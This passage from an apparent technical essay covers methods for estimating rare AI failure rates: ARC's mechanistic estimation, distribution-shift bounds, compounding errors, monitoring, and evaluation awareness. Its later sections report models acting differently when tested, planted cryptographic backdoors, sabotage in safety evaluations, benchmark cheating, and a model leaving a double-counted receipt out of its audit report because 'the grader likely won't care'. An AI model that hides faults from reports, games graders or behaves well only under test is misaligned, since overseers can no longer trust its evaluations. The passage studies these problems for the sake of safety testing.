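Wu and Hilton fitted their curve using the true probabilities, which a tester of a real model wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the curve. They replaced the loss with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Without the curve, the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

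Parulekar and Liu also added a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations. It starts from a distribution fitted to the activations on ordinary inputs and scores each activation by how close it brings the target token to being ranked first. Splitting relies on small changes, which are easier to make to activations than to text because nothing lies halfway between two words. However, the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, and this led to some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal inputs.

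When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this splitting method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized far more, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to overestimate.

A tester who fears missed failures might therefore prefer QLD, but a loss that strongly favours overestimates can rank a useless estimate above a more accurate one. If an event has a true probability of one in a million, an estimate 20 times too low has an Itakura–Saito loss of 16.0. An estimate of 1, meaning certainty, has a loss of only 12.8.

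### Random networks and trained ones

ARC has since turned to simpler networks. According to Hilton, it is pursuing a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it at least as well. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm cannot rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, and has to identify the structure that makes them alike.

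The clearest success so far is on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks like those in the relu examples. ARC studied wide MLPs at initialisation, when their weights are still random. Its algorithm extends the Gaussian method with more statistics on the shape of each distribution. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best algorithms estimated the average output more accurately than random sampling did with the same amount of computation. This held for computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and the advantage was even greater for rare events.

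Training gives the weights structure that this algorithm doesn't take into account. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), states that the method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer MLPs.

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched random sampling. Even the smallest language model in Larsen's experiment on refusals was about 16 million times larger than that network. For a model like the bank's assistant, mechanistic estimation is therefore still a research aim.

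### Describing dangerous inputs instead of finding them

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how developers with a good estimator would estimate the probability of catastrophe from a network's weights, then adjust the weights to lower that probability. They could do this without having seen a catastrophe. This would be a form of relaxed adversarial training, which uses descriptions of dangerous inputs.

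Suppose the bank's red team suspects that the assistant would disclose a balance to an executor, someone who settles a dead customer's affairs. The assistant asks for a court reference, and the red team can't invent a convincing one. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack fails and the team has nothing to report. In the relaxed version, the team reports the description "a message from an executor with a genuine court reference". If α stands for the description, then:

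Pr[failure] ≥ Pr[α is true of the message] × Pr[failure, given α]

If one message in 10,000 fits the description and the assistant fails on 2% of those, they alone cause two failures per million messages. The bank can use its records to estimate how common such messages are, but it has none to test, so it needs an estimator for the failure rate.

Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can't write convincing newspaper articles from 2032, because they don't know who will be president. But they could fill in the president's name and other details at random, and a tiny share of the articles would be convincing. An estimator might then reveal that three units in the network each respond to one detail, and that the model would misbehave if all three were active. Developers could train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour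 without knowing what would activate each unit.

The main objection is that dangerous inputs may be much harder to describe than to recognise. RSA-2048 is a published number that nobody has factorised. A model could easily recognise the correct factors by multiplying them, and it could be set to misbehave only when they appear in its input. A red team that didn't suspect this trigger would have no reason to describe it. If the team did suspect it and filled in the factors at random, a correct pair would be so improbable that training would ignore it. Someone in Hilton's audience raised the same concern about human tastes, saying that nobody could have predicted that people would like ice cream, or why it would have to be frozen.

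Hilton pointed out that a distribution can be defined indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody could easily produce such an input, but an estimator might still reason about the whole class. A network that misbehaves only on such inputs also has to check for them itself, so an adversary who could read its internals might find the check there instead of guessing the trigger. This wouldn't help if the dangerous behaviour arose only after the model had received new information or had more time to reason, because the network might then contain no check to find.

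### Is accurate estimation too hard?

Complexity theory gives a general reason to doubt that a good estimator exists. A logic puzzle can be turned into a network so that an accurate estimate of the network's failure probability would show whether the puzzle has a solution. Estimating that probability accurately is therefore at least NP-hard. The same construction is used to prove that verification is NP-complete.

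ARC replies that useful estimates don't have to be accurate for every network. It illustrates this with 3-SAT puzzles, which set conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition typically rules out one of the eight combinations of three variables, so a random assignment meets it with probability 7/8. Treating the conditions as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^C for the chance of meeting all C of them. For one puzzle with five variables and three conditions, the estimate is 67%, while the true figure is 62.5%, or 20 of the 32 assignments.

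The estimate (7/8)^C is exactly right on average for puzzles drawn at random, even when nobody can feasibly solve the particular puzzle. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes more refined methods that compete with sampling on random 3-SAT counting problems.

If someone chose the puzzle because it has many solutions, the formula can be badly wrong. A trained network resembles such a puzzle, since training selected its weights from a vast number of possibilities. But training used a limited amount of computation, so that amount was enough to obtain whatever information guided the selection. ARC hopes to build an estimator that starts by treating the network as random and then takes in the same information over the course of training. The estimate could still be inaccurate, as long as it used all the information that the model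 or its training used. ARC hopes that if a model sometimes deliberately chose to cause a catastrophe, some of that information would reveal it.

This reply avoids the worst-case result but doesn't show that such an estimator can be built. It also depends on the evaluator having access to the training process. If a supplier had planted the secret string in the assistant's training data, an estimator that followed the training could in principle take it into account, but a bank that received only the finished weights might be unable to tell that the string had been planted. Hilton accepts that a mechanistic algorithm may need some "advice" that points out a hidden trigger, and the matching sampling principle includes no method for finding that advice.

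### Matolcsi's criticisms

David Matolcsi, who spent a year working on ARC's research programme, is pessimistic about it in *Low Probability Estimation*. His greatest worry is that good estimation may be impossible. He asks how likely ChatGPT is to answer a prompt of ten random dictionary words with a response of at least 100 words that ends in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

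When Matolcsi wrote, ARC's evidence was a mathematical result for a toy problem and a simple method that had performed worse than importance sampling. ARC's 2026 work on random networks is stronger evidence than either, but it doesn't answer his question about ChatGPT, a trained model that writes long replies.

Matolcsi also doubts that estimates can be right for the inputs that a model meets in use. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three appearing together would be (2/10,000)^3, or about one in 125 billion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, which would make the real probability far higher. The network's weights may contain no information about this correlation,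 because it comes from the people who write the prompts.

The bank would face the same problem if the secret string were the word "unauthorised" and an estimator treated each letter separately. Multiplying the ordinary frequencies of the 12 letters gives a probability of about one in a trillion that a 400-letter message contains the word, although one customer message in 1,000 does. A language model has learned English spelling, so an estimator that used everything in the weights might correct most of this error. But the weights wouldn't show how many of this bank's customers report unauthorised payments.

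ARC holds that an estimator doesn't need to know more than the model does. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for catching a model that is planning a catastrophe, but this standard makes the method much less useful for ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually doesn't know how often its users will trigger a fault. He also finds the standard unclear. If "what the model knows" means whatever training has built into the weights, he still couldn't explain the idea after his year at ARC. If it means the model's own belief about when it will get a chance to cause the catastrophe, the task is to extract that belief, and he doesn't see how following a distribution through the layers would help.

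He is more favourable to using low probability estimation as a training signal. The estimates wouldn't have to be true probabilities, as long as lowering them made the model safer, and he thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful. An adversary would propose distributions, and training would lower the estimate on each one. He expects it would be very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and harder still to predict that the model might misbehave on it without being able to name a single example. The estimator would also have to be very reliable, because training might otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum saw a version of this when the risk they measured fell sharply in models that had stopped giving usable answers.

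## What does a result say about inputs drawn from elsewhere?

Forecasts based on old conversations can be wrong because customers send the new model different messages. But if the new messages are similar enough to the old ones, a failure rate measured on the old ones still limits how high the failure rate on the new ones can be. Two inequalities show how similar they have to be.

### Two bounds

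Let p be the failure probability under the reference distribution D, and let Q now stand for the distribution of messages in use. Suppose no message is more than κ times as likely under Q as under D. If p(x) is the elicitation probability of message x, replacing each Q(x) with κD(x) can only increase the total:

Pr[failure under Q] = Σ Q(x)p(x) ≤ Σ κD(x)p(x) = κp

The other inequality uses the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q give to any one set of messages. If mortgage questions make up 3% of messages under D and 4% under Q, for example, d is at least 0.01. Changing D into Q means moving a share d of the probability from some messages to others. At worst, the messages that lose probability never fail and those that gain it always fail, so:

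Pr[failure under Q] ≤ p + d

Suppose p is one in a million and the bank receives a million messages a month, so that p alone would imply one expected disclosure a month. If κ = 50, the failure probability in use is at most 5 × 10^−5, or 50 expected disclosures a month. If the bank knows only that d = 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, or about 10,000 a month. The measured value of p then barely affects the bound, since a value 100 times higher would raise it only to 0.0101. For p + d to stay near one in a million, d would also have to be about one in a million or less, and the bank would need millions of messages to check that.

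In the three-query example, the failure probability rose from 0.000308 to about 0.0021 when list requests went from 0.1% to 1% of messages. For that change, κ is 10 and d is 0.009, so the bounds are 0.0031 and 0.0093. If the bank also knew that no message had an elicitation probability above 0.2, it could replace d with 0.2d in the second bound and get 0.0021, which matches the true figure. But random tests can't establish that limit, because it applies to every message.

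Both bounds assume covariate shift, meaning the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same. A network with fixed weights and settings meets this condition if the state includes everything its output depends on. The bounds no longer apply if the bank updates the model or raises its temperature. They may also not hold if what counts as a failure depends on facts outside the state. For example, the same answer to the same question may become a disclosure after a customer cancels a power of attorney.

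A small κ limits how much worse a network can do on the new distribution, but it doesn't show which of several networks will do best there. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which no learning algorithm can reliably find an error-free classifier without data from the new distribution, even though no input is more than twice as likely under the new distribution as under the original.

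### Why κ is hard to know

The density ratio is Q(x)/D(x), and κ is its largest value. If customers send a message that D never produces, D(x) is zero and no finite κ is large enough. This happens whenever the bank adds a feature, such as payments, that its test messages don't mention.

One remedy is to treat messages that D never produces separately, as *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) does with a term for inputs outside the range of the original distribution. If these messages make up a share η of those in use, and κ applies to the rest, the failure probability is at most κp + η. With p = 10^−6, κ = 50 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.00105, and about 95% of it comes from η.

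κ can be infinite even when D could produce every input. Suppose each message has a risk score, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the assistant fails when the score exceeds 5. If the standard deviation in use is 1.1, the density ratio grows without limit as scores get more extreme. The failure rate rises from about 0.29 to 2.7 per million, although the average score is unchanged. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) concludes that the tail of the density ratio is crucial to whether a risk measured on one distribution carries over to another. Much existing work avoids the problem by assuming that the ratio is bounded, or that it is unbounded but known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

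The bank can't estimate κ from failures it has never seen. If D covers every message in use, the failure probability changes by exactly the average density ratio among the failures that occur under D:

Pr[failure under Q] = p × (average of Q(x)/D(x) over failures under D)

In the three-query example, that average is about 6.8, because nearly two thirds of failures come from list requests, which become ten times as common. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the bank has no failing messages to average over. The density ratios of ordinary messages may all be close to 1, but they don't show whether failing messages have become more common.

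A larger sample of ungraded messages helps only with the kinds of message that appear in it. Suppose one kind rises from one message in a million to one in 10,000, so that κ is at least 100. A sample of 10,000 old messages will almost certainly contain none of that kind, and a sample of 10,000 new messages will contain one on average. That single message could equally belong to a kind that has always made up one in 10,000.

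### The worst result over a family

When a threat model specifies a family of distributions, the bank has to find the worst result over that family. Researchers call this distributionally robust verification, and *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) states the task formally:

for every p₀ in P₀, ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0

P₀ is the family of input distributions, φ(p₀) is the distribution of the network's outputs when its inputs follow p₀, and ψ is a number that is positive when the outputs break the requirement. For the bank, ψ could be the failure probability minus the highest rate it will accept.

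A common choice is a contaminated family, in which a fraction 1 − α of inputs follows a known distribution and the remaining α can follow any distribution. The worst-case failure probability is then (1 − α)p plus α times the highest elicitation probability of any input. For the three queries and α = 0.01, this is 0.0023. This is easy to calculate only because we know that the highest elicitation probability is 0.2.

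Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, tried to find the worst case for systems too complex to analyse exactly. They used ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk. The input is a starting state of between 4 and 47 numbers, and the result is the average reward per step. Their method has four steps:

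1. Simulate 200 random starts and train three small networks to predict the result from the starting state. Together they form an "imprecise neural network", whose upper and lower estimates are the highest and lowest of the three predictions.
2. Use a verification tool, Sherlock, to find the start where the three networks disagree most. Simulate 200 starts in a small box around it, and retrain the networks on all the data.
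3. Repeat step 2 until there have been 20 rounds, which brings the total to 4,200 simulations.
4. Use Sherlock to find the lowest estimate anywhere in the explored regions, and subtract a safety margin.

The explored regions also determine the family of distributions. Dutta and colleagues mix uniform distributions over these regions, then contaminate the mixture with a share α of any other distribution. They count the full range of starts as one of the regions, so the mixture can include a uniform distribution over all possible starts.

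Their theorem guarantees that, for every distribution in the family, the result falls between the lower and upper estimates, widened by a margin of λβ on each side, with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Here β is a training setting that penalises wide estimates. The experiments used λ = 20 for a 95% guarantee, and the margin was 0.02 when β was 0.001. Limiting the chance of failure to one in a million would need λ = 1,000,000 and a margin of 1,000, far larger than any published score. Reducing β would shrink the margin but let the estimates become wider.

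The theorem also assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that training has minimised the worst-case loss exactly. Training on 4,200 simulations can only approximate that minimum, and the theorem doesn't account for the error. The experimental results are therefore useful evidence about the method, but the theorem's full guarantee doesn't apply to them.

In a check with 20,000 uniformly random starts per task, more than 99% of results were above the calculated lower limit on every task. Dutta and colleagues also compared their intervals with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past data to set an interval for the next result from the same distribution. When the test starts came from a different distribution, conformal intervals contained the result in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the task, and fell short of the 95% target on six of the ten tasks. Dutta and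 colleagues' intervals contained the result in at least 99% of cases on all ten.

This comparison provides little evidence about large shifts, because the shift it tested was too mild to cause much harm. Averaged over the ten tasks, conformal prediction's coverage was 94.8% with the shift and 94.7% without it. The new intervals were also sometimes much wider, and for balancing a single pole they were 35 times as wide. A robust version of conformal prediction had 99% coverage on that task with an interval as narrow as the original, but the user must choose in advance how large a shift to allow for.

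The family came from the search procedure, not from records of how robots start in practice. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) advises readers to check whether the distribution in a statistical guarantee arises naturally or was constructed. The bank could build a more natural family from its own history by measuring how much the share of each kind of message has varied between months, regions and customer groups.

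Real users' prompts can vary widely. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts in WildChat using MAUVE, which gives lower scores to sets of texts that are less similar. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between prompts from different places. When tested on prompts from new users or a later period, models lost an average of 73% of comparisons against models whose training prompts matched those users or included that period. The average was 88% when the difference was between groups of users. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and may have preferred the winning answer by only a small margin, so these figures are not failure rates. They suggest that a bank shouldn't assume that results from one group of customers apply to another.

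### Inputs that the system creates

Even if customers never change, an assistant can reach unfamiliar states through its own actions. The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert from recorded examples. Suppose the bank tests its assistant on conversations that its clerks conducted. At each step, the bank compares the assistant's action with the clerk's, and the two differ with probability ε. A competent clerk reached every state in this test. If the assistant opens the wrong record after deployment, it enters a state that the test never covered.

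Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the model's total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to εT². The first error can happen at any of T steps, each with probability at most ε, and it can spoil up to T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the possibilities are:

| Assumption | Expected number of bad steps |
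|---|---|
| An error affects only its own step | εT = 0.1 |
| Every step after the first error is also bad | about 4.9 |
| Ross and Bagnell's upper bound | εT² = 10 |

The true number can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds it, up to a constant factor, by the smaller of T and εT².

The chance of at least one error is still at most εT, or 10%, because the assistant follows the clerk's path until the first error. The faster rate therefore matters less to the bank if even one disclosure is unacceptable. But ε has to include every departure from the clerk's behaviour. A grader that counts only disclosures would pass a wrong lookup that might lead to a disclosure three messages later.

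*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a condition under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If ε is the error rate on states that the model itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 2, the bound is 0.2 instead of 10. For u to be this small, the expert must be able to recover quickly, as a clerk can by closing a wrongly opened record before reading from it. If the mistake has already sent money to a fraudster, u may be very large.

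Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to obtain a low error rate on the states the model itself reaches. The model acts, the expert says what to do in the states it reaches, and those answers go into the training data. A tester can use the same idea by running the assistant through whole conversations and counting each as one test. This measures the effects of compounding errors directly, as long as the simulated customers and tools respond realistically.

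Supervision during a test can hide some of these effects. Suppose a clerk takes over each reply with probability β in a conversation of T replies. Ross and colleagues' analysis implies that the states in the test and in unsupervised use differ by a total variation distance d of at most Tβ. If β is 0.1% and a conversation has ten replies, d could be as high as 0.01, so a measured failure rate of one in a million would not rule out a rate of about 1% in unsupervised use.

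*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that compounding need not make long tasks harder to learn. It bounds the extra loss using the chance that a model departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence. If that chance is 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra loss is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The εT² bound gives 10 because it starts from an error rate of 0.001 per step, which allows a departure in up to 10% of sequences.

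Foster and colleagues proved that standard training with logarithmic loss, which is how language models learn to predict text, can control errors over whole sequences. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the bound on how much worse the trained model does than the expert grows only linearly with T. The proof assumes that some model in the class can match the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. The result concerns what training can achieve with a given amount of data. If a tester knows only the per-step error rate, the older bound still applies, and there are examples with just three states in which it can't be improved.

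Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, rather than quadratically, when actions are continuous quantities such as the forces a robot applies. This can happen even if the system naturally dampens small disturbances, because a smooth imitator can destabilise it. Planning several actions at once can avoid the problem, as can training on sufficiently varied expert movements. The quadratic bound doesn't help here because it depends on how often the imitator exactly matches the expert, and a robot almost never applies exactly the same force.

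### Monitoring after release

The bank can also watch for changes once the assistant is in use. Some monitors track the inputs or a model's scores, while others check whether failures have become more common.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that detects shifts in the scores of classifiers that flag unsafe text. The monitor compares the latest scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised a correct alarm in 86.8% of 800 simulated runs. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the monitor was recalibrated.

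These shifts were easy to notice because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. Leong points out that the test measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. So an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate, and its accuracy may also fall without triggering one.

A small change in the tail is much harder to detect. Two random sets of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by more than 0.19 on this statistic about 5% of the time. If one message in 1,000 changes, the true gap is at most 0.001, even if every changed message causes a disclosure. In the example where the standard deviation of risk scores rises to 1.1, the gap is about 0.023, but failures become more than nine times as common. Similar averages, or even similar overall distributions, are therefore weak evidence of a similar failure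 rate.

Monitoring failures directly avoids this problem but requires graded outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that raises an alarm when the average failure rate since release demonstrably exceeds the rate before release plus a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, no matter how often the bank checks or how the inputs change.

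This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit the delay before a true one. Suppose the assistant discloses a balance in 3 of every 10,000 messages for ten months, and then the rate triples to 9. If the tolerance is 3 per 10,000, the average since release has to exceed 6 to raise an alarm, which takes another ten months even if the bank counts every failure. An average over recent months would react faster but would need its own control on false alarms.

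Rare failures further delay detection because people can grade only a small share of outputs. If the disclosure rate rises from one in a million messages to 50 in a million, and people check 10,000 of the million messages sent each month, they will take two months on average to find one disclosure. By then, about 100 will have occurred.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for human grading by having a model grade many more outputs and using a small set of human grades to correct its bias. They prove that the limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the model's grades are. Methods with no human grades need assumptions about the model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues consider hard to validate. But a small set of human-graded outputs will usually contain no rare failures, so it can't show how many of them the model misses.

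After an alarm, the bank needs to find out what has changed. *WATCH* (2025) describes monitors that adapt to mild changes in the inputs and help distinguish an extreme change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. If customers have started asking about a new product, the bank needs a new sample of messages. If the same messages now produce different results, the bank should first check whether the model, its tools or the rule for what counts as a disclosure has changed.

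## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

The bank's test messages may match its customers' messages in topic, length and wording, yet differ in a detail that affects the assistant's output. For example, every test account might hold a round number of pounds. If the assistant keeps balances secret only when they are round numbers, the bank has unknowingly sampled from the wrong distribution.

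Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Test results can be unrepresentative of real use whenever the model's outputs depend on a cue that is common in tests and rare in use, or the reverse, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

### A thousandfold error

Suppose the assistant discloses a balance in 1% of replies when the cue is missing and never when it is present. Real messages never contain the cue, but 999 in every 1,000 test messages do.

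| | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages without the cue | 0.001 | 1 |
| Failure probability without the cue | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 messages | 0.1 | 100 |

There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests contain no failures. The bank would then report an upper bound of 3 failures per 10,000 messages. The rate in use is 100 per 10,000, so a million messages a month would produce 10,000 disclosures.

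The density-ratio bound, κp, still holds. Messages without the cue are 1,000 times as likely in use as in tests, so κp is 1,000 × 10^−5, or 1%, which equals the true failure rate. But the bank can't calculate κ without knowing which detail is the cue. Even if it knew, it would have to multiply its upper bound on p by 1,000, and could claim only that at most 30% of messages fail.

With 300,000 tests, the bank would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the measured rate would still be about one in 100,000, the same as for an assistant that failed at that rate on every kind of message. To tell the two assistants apart, someone would have to notice that none of the failing messages involved a round balance.

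### Srivastava's limits

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) states the problem as a set of theorems. The model has a hidden yes-or-no variable, z, that depends on the input. When z = 0, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's. The variable equals 1 for at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real ones. L is the difference in average harm between the two contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

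A tester runs m random tests and estimates the average harm in real use, without knowing whether the model is the safe one or the unsafe one. For at least one of the two models:

average error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that no test input has z = 1. In that case the two models give identical answers, so the tester makes the same estimate for both, although their true levels of harm differ by at least δL.

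This version assumes that the two models never give the same output when z = 1. The bank's faulty assistant behaves correctly in 99% of those cases, so each test exposes it with probability 10^−5. Srivastava extends the theorem to models that differ in only some of these cases. One inequality in the statement of the extension is reversed, but the proof uses the correct one. Following that proof with δ = 1, L = 0.01 and 10,000 tests gives an average error of at least 0.23 percentage points. That is more than seven times the upper bound of 0.03% that the bank would report after a clean test.

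The theorem can apply to ordinary models, because it requires only a condition that is rare in tests and common in use. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. The theorem also assumes that the tester has no inputs from real use and that the model shows no trace of the fault when z = 0, though a trained network might well show some.

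Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers, who choose each input based on earlier answers, is much weaker. The proof places the triggering inputs at random, so each new input has probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chooses it. But this also makes triggering inputs equally rare in real use, on average. The bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), where m is the number of tests. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, it is about 0.0002 for 100 tests and zero for 1,000. So the bound doesn't show that adaptive testers must miss a model that fails often in use.

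Srivastava uses cryptography to make failures common in use but nearly impossible to find in testing. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if a secret function turns one part into the other. Someone with the function's key can easily produce matching pairs, but a tester without it has almost no chance of finding one. In the theorem, every real input is a matching pair, so the model misbehaves throughout real use and practically never in tests.

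This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to compute the secret function. It also requires someone to put a matching pair into every real input. Replaying one real input would expose the model. The theorem therefore describes sabotage by someone who controls the traffic. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

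### Triggers that someone plants

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone deliberately builds into a model, such as the bank's secret string. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious developer can add one to any machine learning model using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testers who see only the model's outputs can't detect it. For one family of training methods, which use randomly chosen features, the proof also covers testers who have the weights and training data.

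The paper calls these results decisive evidence against current ways of holding outside developers accountable. They show that no general method can detect every backdoor, but not that ordinary training produces undetectable ones by accident. The stronger proof also doesn't cover the way developers train large language models.

Practical detection methods look for traces that triggers often leave. Some check whether triggered inputs produce a separate cluster of activations, and others test whether small changes to an input disrupt the trigger. Srivastava points out that a cryptographic trigger need not leave either trace. A cruder backdoor, or a cue the model learned by chance, may still leave one.

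Researchers have also trained models to behave differently in tests, so that they can study detection with a known answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a language model to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data that code handles) during evaluations but not in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the team adjusted the model's activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This was easier than finding an unknown trigger, because the habit was harmless and the researchers knew what to look for.

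### How often models recognise tests

Current models can often identify a test when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The experiment didn't measure whether models look for signs of a test unprompted, or change their behaviour in response to them.

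A model can be much better at recognising tests than its mentions of them suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from AISI, which tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. But when AISI gave it pairs of real data and synthetic copies and asked it to tell them apart, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 actively continued an act of sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, but AISI says it can't be confident that this low rate represents behaviour in real use.

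Anthropic also looked for unstated signs that a model suspected a test, using a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one expense audit, an early version of Opus 5 counted a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but it didn't do so in its final report. The translated activations included "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned a grader.

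cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses similar measurements on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's automated judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices changed, which is cheema's main complaint. Without the direction and size of the effect, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

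*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the evaluator to consider the results reliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Let t be the failure rate when a model treats a state as a test, r the rate when it treats the state as real, and w the share of tests that it treats as real. Then:

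measured failure rate = (1 − w) × t + w × r

In the bank's example, t is zero, r is 0.01 and w is 0.001. Testing understates the danger if r is higher than t and overstates it if t is higher, and both have occurred in experiments.

Researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

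The models' success seemed to depend most on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attack. The wrong guesses may not have caused the failures, since harder cases might have led to both. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

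Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence of cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the line makes Fable 5.2 treat every run as a test and has no other effect, then t is 7% and r is at least 34%, since the model may also have taken some of the runs without the line for tests. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and this comparison used only one environment.

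Other researchers have changed the activations instead of the prompt. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to take misaligned actions in some planted scenarios when Anthropic steered it away from mentioning tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness in that model modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic notes that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, suppressing that check would also weaken a defence that works with real users.

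*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being tested in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the answers. A high recognition rate therefore means that a test result depends on t and r being similar, not that the result is wrong. Evaluators have to check that similarity for each model and each kind of failure.

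### Replay, mistakes and internals

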